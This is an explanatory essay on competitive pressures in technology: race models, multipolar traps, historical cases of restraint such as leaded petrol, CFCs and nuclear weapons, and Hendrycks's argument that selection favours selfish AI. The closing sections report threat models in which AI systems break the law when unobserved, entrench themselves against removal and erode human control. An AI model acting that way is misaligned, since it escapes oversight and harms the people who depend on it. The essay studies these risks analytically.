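One objection to race models is that prizes are rarely all or nothing. Google entered the search business in 1998, years after its first competitors, and companies that come second in a market often earn plenty of money. Customers, courts and insurers can also punish carelessness. The table shows how each of these factors would change the two-firm race when a disaster costs each firm 50.

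| Change to the race | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | A firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 56 | −2 | 25 | Fast |
| The winner gets 60 and the loser 40 | 45 | 32.8 | 21.2 | 25 | Same as its rival |
| A firm whose system causes a disaster also pays a fine of 100 | 42.5 | 33.5 | −2.5 | 12.5 | Same as its rival |
| Buyers value safety, so fast beats careful only 60% of the time | 45 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 25 | Careful |

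Any one of these changes ends the prisoner's dilemma. Sharing the prize works even if the shares are quite unequal, as long as the winner takes less than about 81. In the last row, a firm should be careful even if it has no trust in its rival. Companies may then compete to look safest, which people call a "race to the top".

Insurance can make a fine affect firms before anything goes wrong. If an insurer covered the fine of 100 at its expected cost, a firm with a careful rival would pay 2.5 in advance if it was careful and 22.5 if it was fast. In nineteenth-century America, where steam boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured, which gave factory owners a reason to keep them in good repair.

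The objection shows that competition does not lead to recklessness by itself, but these remedies have limits. Buyers can't easily tell a 25 percent risk of disaster from a 5 percent one, because even at 25 percent, three-quarters of fast winners would cause no disaster. Punishment may also fail to deter. Boeing was hurrying to match a new fuel-efficient Airbus when it developed the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people and costing the company more than $20 billion. Boeing knew that customers, courts and regulators would punish it for an unsafe plane, but this did not prevent the crashes.

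A court also cannot collect more than a company owns. If a firm is worth 100, a fine of 1,000 deters it no more than a fine of 100 would. Insurers would struggle to price a new kind of disaster because they have no past claims to go on. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect. The remedies therefore work better against frequent accidents of limited size than against the rare, enormous ones in the race models.

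### Multipolar traps

Competition can do damage even when there is no finishing line to race towards. In his essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm has one, each earns $700. Then one owner switches his off and earns $999, while everyone else's income drops to $699. Others copy him, and eventually the farms are back to earning nothing.

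Each filter costs $300 a month and produces $1,000 of benefits, but its owner receives only $1 of them. The other $999 is an externality. Once the lake is dirty, an owner who switched his filter back on alone would lose $299 a month, so even someone who badly wants a clean lake can't afford to start. In a multipolar trap like this one, competition among many parties forces each to give up something they all value, because those who keep it lose. According to the EA Crux Project's *Multipolar Trap*, Alexander gives ten examples, including the prisoner's dilemma.

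Alexander calls the pattern Moloch, after a god to whom people sacrificed children, a name he takes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He asks who keeps a system going if everybody in it hates it. In the lake example, the fish farmers themselves keep it going, although none of them wants a dirty lake. This can happen without a villain, so removing the greediest farmer would achieve little.

Alexander also explains why life is not already unbearable. People sometimes have resources to spare, so they can keep things that don't help them compete. Physical limits also protect them, since an employer has to let workers sleep if they are to work well. Competition often pushes firms and politicians to please people, because firms need customers and politicians need votes. People can also coordinate, for example through a government that fines farmers who switch off their filters. Alexander worries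 that technology weakens these protections, because an employer with machines that never sleep no longer depends on rested workers. He thinks the only lasting escape is a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to stop the competition. But people would then rely on a single system that nobody could replace, which would also be a loss of control.

The economist Elinor Ostrom found that people often escape destructive competition without much government. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who used to fight over the best spots. They agreed on a list of fishing sites, drew lots for them each September and moved along by one site every day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. Cheating was easy to notice, because a fisher who arrived at his own site would find the cheat there.

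Ostrom's cases show that groups can avoid multipolar traps. But the Alanya fishers numbered only about a hundred, knew one another and met every day. A rule is much harder to maintain among strangers who can hide what they do and may win by breaking it just once.

### Harm that nobody directs

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch applies this kind of reasoning to an economy run by AI. He starts with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives if different people lead at different times. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than persuading just one of them. Critch calls the group's walk a robust agent-agnostic process because the result hardly depends on who does what.

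In the harmful example, the "production web", companies adopt AI software that does the work of managers, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow. They sell people goods at very low prices, so courts and regulators can't easily show that anyone has been harmed. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

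Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. In one, companies stop using banks because they are too slow, and in another the banks are automated too. Every version ends the same way because faster producers replace slower ones. If this is right, shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would not help much, since another would take its place. Critch recommends also reducing the competitive pressure. He adds that some processes that continue regardless of who takes part are good, such as the routines that keep well-run organisations safe.

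One reader who admires the post objects that it assumes companies always make the most efficient change available. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers may rebel. This would make the outcome the post describes slower and less certain, though competition might still cause it eventually. Another reader thinks the main danger is instead what AI systems themselves aim for. If each company's AI did exactly what its owners wanted, the owners could tell it to stop before the water ran out.

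Whether that objection succeeds depends on how much alignment adds to an AI system's price or slows it down. If a system that serves people well is as cheap and fast as one that does not, competition gives companies no reason to drop it. If it is 10 percent slower, competition will put pressure on companies to drop it. Even perfectly obedient systems would leave a problem, because a company's owners might be happy for their system to use up someone else's water.

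Critch also imagines two countries that each threaten to destroy the other in response to any attack. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone, whether a machine launches the weapons or people do so under public orders to retaliate. But it can matter a great deal who has the job, at least when that person has time to think. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov judged a Soviet missile alarm to be false, and someone else might have believed it.

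### Rivalry between states

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, made the broader historical argument that military and economic competition forces societies to adopt new technologies. He was answering the many scholars who held that technology merely opens a door and never forces people to do anything. As he put it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a new technology for a while, but if another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first must eventually adopt it too or lose its land, trade or people to the second. Whatever helps a society compete survives, even if most people in that society would have preferred to live without it.

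Dafoe's examples include farming, which spread even though it probably made most people less healthy. Japan had limited its contact with the outside world for more than two centuries when Americans arrived in steam warships in 1853 and demanded trade. Within a few decades it had railways, factories and a modern navy. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states generally adopt technology faster when they compete more intensely, because their leaders fear attack or coercion.

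Historians who study how particular inventions developed object that they find people making choices and no sign of an unstoppable force. Early cyclists and makers disagreed about what a bicycle should look like, and the design could have turned out differently. Dafoe accepts this kind of evidence but thinks it is about a different question. Rivalry can explain why nearly every large country built railways, but not why they chose different track widths. This sensible compromise also means that people may keep much of their choice over a technology's design after losing the choice of whether to have it, and the design can determine who benefits.

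Critics also worry that talk of inevitability gives leaders an excuse. A company or general who says "we have no choice" may in fact have one, and people who believe them won't look for alternatives. Dafoe answers that people waste their efforts where competition will cancel them out, so they need to know where that will happen. Both points can be true, and telling a real constraint from an excuse requires asking what would happen to a particular company or country that refused to go along.

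The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest often wiped out states before 1945 but has very rarely done so since. Costa Rica has survived without an army since abolishing it in 1948. It could safely do so partly because the other countries of the Americas had signed a treaty the year before, promising to help defend any member that was attacked.

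## Can a technology that competition favours be stopped?

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think a technology that competition favours cannot be stopped. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They believe physics and economic incentives have already roughly determined which technologies people will develop and in what order.

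Those who argue that such a technology can't be stopped rely partly on inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. A German and a British engineer ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Societies that had no contact also developed similar things. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigated fields, street grids, money and tax officials in a civilisation that had developed apart from theirs for over 10,000 years.

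This is good evidence that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but it provides little evidence about whether bans work, because nobody tried to ban aluminium or jet engines. It also gives some support to the view that a technology can be stopped. If an invention appears as soon as its prerequisites do, whoever controls a scarce prerequisite can hold the invention back. Barnett and his co-founders note that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 only about two years after enough computing power for it became available.

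The founders' examples of attempted bans are more relevant. Catholic monarchs censored printers and still could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. The founders set aside nuclear power as too easy to restrict to be a good test, because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. They accept human cloning as an exception, but say cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

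They end up defending a narrower claim than the image of the stream suggests. When a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", they expect attempts to prevent it to fail, although people may manage to delay or regulate it. This is close to Allan Dafoe's theory that rivalry forces societies to adopt whatever makes them stronger. Their claim can be checked against cases because they state the condition in advance. It could become impossible to refute if its defenders decided after each successful ban that the advantage must have been too small.

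Critics object to the premise that humanity has no say. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies come first. Kulveit, an AI researcher, points out that humanity coordinates badly today but could learn to do it better, and that a well-coordinated civilisation could choose its path. IFP, a Washington think tank, makes a related argument about the order of inventions, citing the American government's influence on nuclear fission, spaceflight and mRNA. Those are mostly examples of speeding up a technology, which one determined government can do alone, whereas stopping one requires everyone who could build it to hold back.

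### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a small amount of tetraethyl lead to petrol stops knocking, the uneven explosion of fuel in an engine. This allowed carmakers to build more powerful engines. Alcohol also prevented knocking, but petrol needed much more of it, and General Motors could not patent it.

People already knew that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and others became delirious. New York City banned leaded petrol and the manufacturers suspended sales. At a conference held by the US Surgeon General the next year, an executive of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, called it a gift of God. The physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal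 use before the public and the government noticed.

An expert committee examined about 250 men over several months. It found no good reason for a ban but recommended longer studies. The government did not fund them, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next forty years. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, argued that the human body naturally contains lead and that small amounts do no harm. Rivals also could not easily warn buyers. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a refiner to stop suggesting in its advertisements that leaded petrol was dangerous.

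The geochemist Clair Patterson ended the industry's control of the science in 1965, when he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests. By then the phase-out had begun, largely for another reason. American carmakers had started fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to meet new smog rules, and because lead ruins the converters, new cars needed unleaded petrol.

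The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. Other countries took much longer to phase out leaded petrol. Innospec, a British-based manufacturer, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

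Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. The UN Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol with preventing 1.2 million early deaths a year. The second figure is rougher because it extends American estimates to the rest of the world.

Leaded petrol shows that people can withdraw a profitable product everywhere, even one that nearly every refiner sold. This does not refute the Mechanize founders, since unleaded petrol worked almost as well. But it is strong evidence against the view that markets correct harms quickly, because drivers got the benefit of lead straight away, while the damage was invisible and fell largely on other people's children.

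### The ozone layer

Midgley also developed the first chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that replaced toxic or flammable ones in refrigerators from about 1930. CFCs were safe for refrigerator owners, but in 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorine from these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

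Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. It first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later revisions required them to stop almost entirely. Every country has ratified it, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

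Substitutes made this much easier. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had resisted controls for years, but it could make the replacements, and a ban would create a market for them. The benefits of cutting CFCs were also unusually large. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. So the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did.

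A small country could still have been better off staying out and letting others protect the ozone layer. The treaty therefore bars its members from trading in CFCs, and in some products that contain them, with countries outside it. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by using CFCs in its refrigerators, and earns $300,000 a year from selling those refrigerators in each of 100 other countries. If 10 of those countries join the treaty, the country loses $3 million a year by staying out, which is less than it saves. If 34 join, it loses $10.2 million and is better off joining. The economist Scott Barrett argues that trade restrictions of this kind turned the problem into something like an assurance game, in which each country does best to join if enough others do.

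Poorer countries also get help with the cost. The members agreed in November 2026 on a fund of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

Cheating is hard to hide because scientists can measure the gases in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Another team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. Measurement does not settle every case, however, and the Ozone Secretariat says that measured levels of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, still do not match what countries report.

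The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The Antarctic hole in 2026 was the seventh largest since 1979, but less severe than the worst holes of the early 2000s. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong polar winds.

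An exemption in the treaty could slow the recovery. It still lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann et al. (2026) put the leakage at 3.6 percent and find that the use is growing. If nothing changes, they expect this to delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

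The gases that eventually replaced CFCs, called HFCs, created a new problem. They spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains. In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, countries agreed to reduce HFCs too. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty worked partly because its members could keep correcting it over nearly forty years.

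### Nuclear weapons

The Mechanize founders regard nuclear weapons as the true test of whether people can control technology, because nothing else does the same job. They are clearly right that no one could prevent the bomb. The United States built it because it feared Germany would, the Soviet Union tested one four years after Hiroshima, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads.

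Limits on how countries used and spread the bomb worked better. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and other countries could easily detect such tests. The three governments left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place underground after that. The treaty ended a visible harm to health but barely slowed the arms race.

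A 1996 treaty to ban all nuclear tests has never come into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2025.

President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 before testing a bomb.

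South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs it had built. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, although they had never had full control over them. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and others dropped programmes that could have led to a bomb.

So many countries have turned down an overwhelming military advantage. This counts against the strongest version of the inevitability argument, but less heavily because some conditions made restraint easier. South Korea could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States had promised to defend it. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop their weapons programmes. Suppliers and inspectors can concentrate on the few kinds of plant that make enriched uranium and plutonium. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory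 without such an alliance, and after Russia's invasions other governments may hesitate to do the same.

The powers that have nuclear weapons have been much less willing to give them up. They have about 12,000 warheads today, far fewer than at the peak but enough to destroy most large cities. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. China, which has never accepted a limit, had about 600 warheads by early 2025 and was adding around 100 a year. The restraint of the past sixty years has also depended partly on luck, as the false alarm of 1983 showed.

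### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that germs were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and they did not want to show poorer countries that a cheap weapon of mass destruction was possible. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it included no inspections.

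The Soviet Union signed the convention and soon began secretly expanding its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of the institutes, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

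In this case a weapon of doubtful military value tempted a superpower because the risk of cheating was low. It was also a failed assurance game, because some Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating, and without inspections nobody could prove otherwise.

The Biological Weapons Convention is difficult to enforce through inspections, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose drug companies' secrets. The convention still has no inspections. Most governments seem to comply anyway, probably because they see little to gain from these weapons and many people find them abhorrent.

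### Cloning and gene editing

Nobody is known to have cloned a person, though no worldwide treaty forbids it. Many countries banned human cloning soon after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States has no federal ban.

Poor results in animals discouraged people from cloning humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and cloned animals often died young. Chinese scientists produced two cloned monkeys in 2018 from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. A doctor who tried this with women would risk many miscarriages and sick children to give parents something few of them want. Competition hardly favoured cloning humans, so the absence of human cloning is weak evidence that people can resist a technology that competition does favour.

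Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to a child's DNA that the child can pass on, is a better test. It could eventually prevent disease or, more speculatively, give children an advantage over others. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third edited child was also born. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a policy on the subject prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, a few of them with exceptions, and that no country expressly allowed them.

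Scientists' disapproval, national laws and the threat of prison have restrained the use of embryo editing in reproduction in the several years since someone proved it was possible. Few parents who carry a genetic disease need editing, because they can usually screen embryos instead. The restraint may weaken if editing becomes safer. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be safe.

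### Temptations that people resisted

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has argued that people forgo valuable technologies more often than talk of inevitability suggests. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns.

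The group has investigated three cases. One is geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. No large country does it, because nobody has done enough research to show that the risks are small. Most climate scientists oppose the research, and campaigners have stopped some experiments.

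Nuclear power is another case. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. The last case is the human challenge trial, where researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. No company used one to get a Covid-19 vaccine approved, although doing so might have saved a month or more. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that 100,000 to a million lives were lost as a result. A summary by the same group gives only "many thousands", so the figure is very uncertain.

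That summary, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, suggests some useful explanations of how restraint works. Regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusing. Building fewer reactors also gave the industry fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, which kept nuclear power expensive and made it easier to oppose. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering argued that nobody had shown it to be safe, and blocked the experiments that might have done so.

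These examples do not prove that people can resist strong competitive pressure. The group says its biggest doubt is about who would have received the benefits. A drug company would probably not have sold many more vaccines by finishing a month earlier, and a power company that replaces coal with nuclear power is not paid for the lives it saves. The decision-makers may have stood to gain $10 billion in cases where society stood to gain $1 trillion. Researchers also found the cases by looking for restraint, so the list can't show how often restraint fails. Finally, some of the restraint was probably a mistake, since a society that can stop harmful technologies can also stop good ones.

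Rivals do not always gain by abandoning a restriction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that these vaccines were less effective, because the best medical research was still in the West. It also argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, because before a technology is invented, people do not have the designs or know how useful it will be.

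### What made restraint work?

The table compares the cases, and its ratings are rough judgements. The test ban has its own row because its outcome was so different from that of nuclear weapons as a whole.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Advantage given up | How visible the harm was | Substitutes | Ease of verification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | A few manufacturers, every government | Small | Low for decades | Good | Easy | No longer sold for cars, after 98 years |
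| CFCs | Some dozens of manufacturers, every government | Small | High after 1985 | Good | Fairly easy | Almost entirely phased out |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | A few states | Small | High | Underground tests | Easy | None since 1980 |
| Nuclear weapons | Dozens of states able to build them | Very large | Very high | Alliances, for some | Moderate | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Nearly every state | Small for nuclear powers | Low | Other weapons | Very hard | Most states comply; the Soviet Union cheated |
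| Cloning and heritable gene editing | Many laboratories and clinics | Small so far | High when known | Embryo screening | Hard | No known clones; three known edited children |

The best predictor of whether a technology can be stopped is whether it has a substitute. Wherever people stopped using a technology almost completely, they had another way to get most of what it gave them. This partly supports the Mechanize founders, but a credible ban can help create the substitute that makes the ban bearable. Chemical companies put serious effort into replacing CFCs only when they expected regulation.

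Verification mattered most where countries distrusted each other. The bans on atmospheric nuclear tests and biological weapons both required rivals to give up something of limited value. The test ban held because other countries could detect violations, but the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban on a huge scale.

Visible harm got people to act, but it was not enough by itself. The deaths in New Jersey were on the front pages in 1924, but sales of leaded petrol resumed within two years because the danger to the public was much harder to see than the danger to the workers. The number of companies involved is a poor guide to whether a technology can be stopped, because a few companies are easier to regulate than thousands but can also organise against regulation more easily, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

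The size of the advantage seems to determine what kind of restraint is possible. People have given up small advantages altogether. They failed to prevent or abolish nuclear weapons, the one very large advantage in the table, but kept them out of most countries' hands. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, especially when only this one was hard.

### How AI compares

Companies and states would give up a very large advantage by forgoing AI. A company with better AI can sell it at once, and a state can use it in its economy and armed forces. AI Impacts expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could with nuclear power or geoengineering. Of AI's features, this advantage makes it hardest to stop and most strongly supports the inevitability argument.

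Whether AI has substitutes depends on what people want to limit. Narrower systems can already predict the shapes of proteins or help a doctor read a scan, so people could have some of the benefits of AI without building systems that act on their own across every kind of work. The Mechanize founders reply that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. If that is right, tools that assist workers are a poor substitute in the long run, and companies that use only such tools will lose to those that automate. The argument is convincing for ordinary commercial work but weaker for superintelligence, because a company gains nothing from a system it can't control, which makes the safer system the better product.

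Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which makes agreement easier than it was for CFCs. These companies also depend on very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. In this respect, training a frontier model is like enriching uranium. But a trained model can be copied like encryption software, and if its developer publishes it or a thief leaks it, nobody can take it back. Restraint is therefore much more likely to work before a model is trained than after it is released.

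People notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a self-driving car hits someone, but a gradual loss of human control might be as hard to notice as lead in the blood, and a sudden one might give no useful warning. AI Impacts observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee syphilis study. A serious but limited accident could likewise change opinion on AI for decades. It could also lead to the wrong rules. After Chernobyl, much of the public turned against all nuclear power, not just badly designed reactors.

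Verification would be easier than for biological weapons in one way, since large data centres need a lot of electricity and cooling and are difficult to hide. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, just as a vaccine factory looks like a weapons plant. Inspectors would therefore need access to the chips or to records of their use, and companies would worry about their secrets, a concern that helped defeat inspections for biological weapons. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability, so any limit based on computing power would have to be revised regularly.

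Scientists' disapproval helped hold back geoengineering and gene editing while few people worked on them. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well for AI, because so many people have already built careers on it. They would have to give up less under a narrower norm against training the most dangerous kinds of system or breaking safety rules.

On these features, AI resembles nuclear weapons more than CFCs. The precedent suggests that governments could delay the most dangerous systems, limit who builds them and ban some uses, but would find it very hard to give up the technology for good. That much restraint has been enough for nuclear weapons so far, because the danger grows with the number of countries that have them and no single bomb can end civilisation. AI Impacts warns that one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, restricting such systems to nine countries,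 the number that now have nuclear weapons, would fall far short of what is needed.

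## Would natural selection favour selfish AI systems?

Unlike a nuclear warhead, which stays the same until someone rebuilds it, AI systems change with every release, and developers base each new one on what worked before. For more than 160 years, some writers have argued that machines which people copy and improve in this way will evolve, and may do so in ways that don't suit people.

After reading Darwin, the English writer Samuel Butler published an 1863 newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", describing machines as a new kind of life that people breed by improving the useful ones. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote his prediction that machines will one day "hold the real supremacy over the world", and that people will be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as farmers treat their livestock, but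 still called for a war to the death against the machines.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that many early predictions of this kind wrongly assumed that evolution always leads to greater intelligence. Evolution can also make organisms simpler. Tapeworms, for example, have lost their guts.

In a 1991 essay, the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin gave a better reason to expect rapid change. Animals do not inherit traits their parents acquired, such as the muscles a blacksmith builds at work, and their mutations are random. Artificial organisms could pass on what they had learned and improve by design, so they would evolve far faster. According to the summary in Lo and Zhao's *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Farmer and Belin thought that control over this evolution could pass from people to the organisms.

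Dan Hendrycks developed the idea into a detailed argument about companies and armies in "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023).

### Hendrycks's argument

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and unequal success, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems have all three. Systems vary because different users want different ones. New systems resemble old ones because developers start from earlier models, reuse training data and imitate their rivals. People then copy some systems much more than others. A lineage, or line of systems descended from one another through copying, retraining or imitation, can therefore spread or die out. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built a new browser on Chrome's underlying technology.

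This step is sound. In some research projects the whole cycle already runs inside a computer. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. But the three conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks himself says that car designs and musical genres meet them, and neither threatens to take control from people. So he still has to show why evolution would make AI dangerous.

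His next premise is that competition weakens deliberate design. A company that uses AI to write its advertisements will check every one at first. After a year without a serious mistake, checking looks like a waste of money, and rivals that have stopped checking can charge less. Later the company gives the system a vague goal and access to a bank account. Armies face the same pressure. In Hendrycks's example, leaders who expect a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but certain defeat without them, may well use them.

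Hendrycks thinks developers have been giving up control in this way for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Today's models learn from data, and nobody fully understands how they work. Developers switched to them because they perform better.

The third premise is that selection tends to favour selfish traits. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others. This requires no intention. A male lion often kills the cubs of rival males, which makes their mother ready to mate sooner, but he doesn't plan to spread his genes. Similarly, an AI system that a company has built its payroll around is likely to last longer than one the company could easily remove. A system that will break the law when nobody is likely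 to notice has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will often get better results.

Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that it includes a system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless, as the power loom did. Evidence that selection favours selfish AI in this sense is therefore not evidence that it favours AI with the goal of dominating people.

Animals often cooperate, so Hendrycks also has to explain why AI systems would not cooperate with people. Vampire bats give blood to hungry companions, who may return the favour. Ants work for close relatives, and cooperative groups can defeat less cooperative ones. Hendrycks argues that none of this would protect people, because very advanced AI systems would gain little from human favours, would have far more in common with one another than with us, and would form more effective groups without us.

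He concludes that the most influential AI systems will tend to erode human control, even if some developers build safe ones, because systems with fewer moral constraints will spread faster. This loss of control could happen quickly, because a generation of AI systems might eventually last only minutes.

### How a small advantage spreads

Suppose one variant of an AI system has 1 percent of the market, and its use grows 10 percent faster than its rivals' with each release. The ratio of its users to its rivals' users starts at 1 to 99, and each release multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The variant has about 10 percent of the market after 25 releases, about 54 percent after 50, and more than 99 percent after 100. Nobody has to plan this, and few people would notice it early on, because the variant at first gains only about a tenth of a percentage point per release.

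The arithmetic is the same whatever gives the variant its advantage. Helpful assistants take over the market if buyers reward accurate and honest help, but assistants that make confident mistakes take over if buyers reward always sounding sure.

Hendrycks relies on a general formula that the geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is how much of a trait a system has, w is how many successors it leaves, Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors, and a bar means an average. The left side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term covers changes made during copying, for example, when developers retrain each new version to be more honest.

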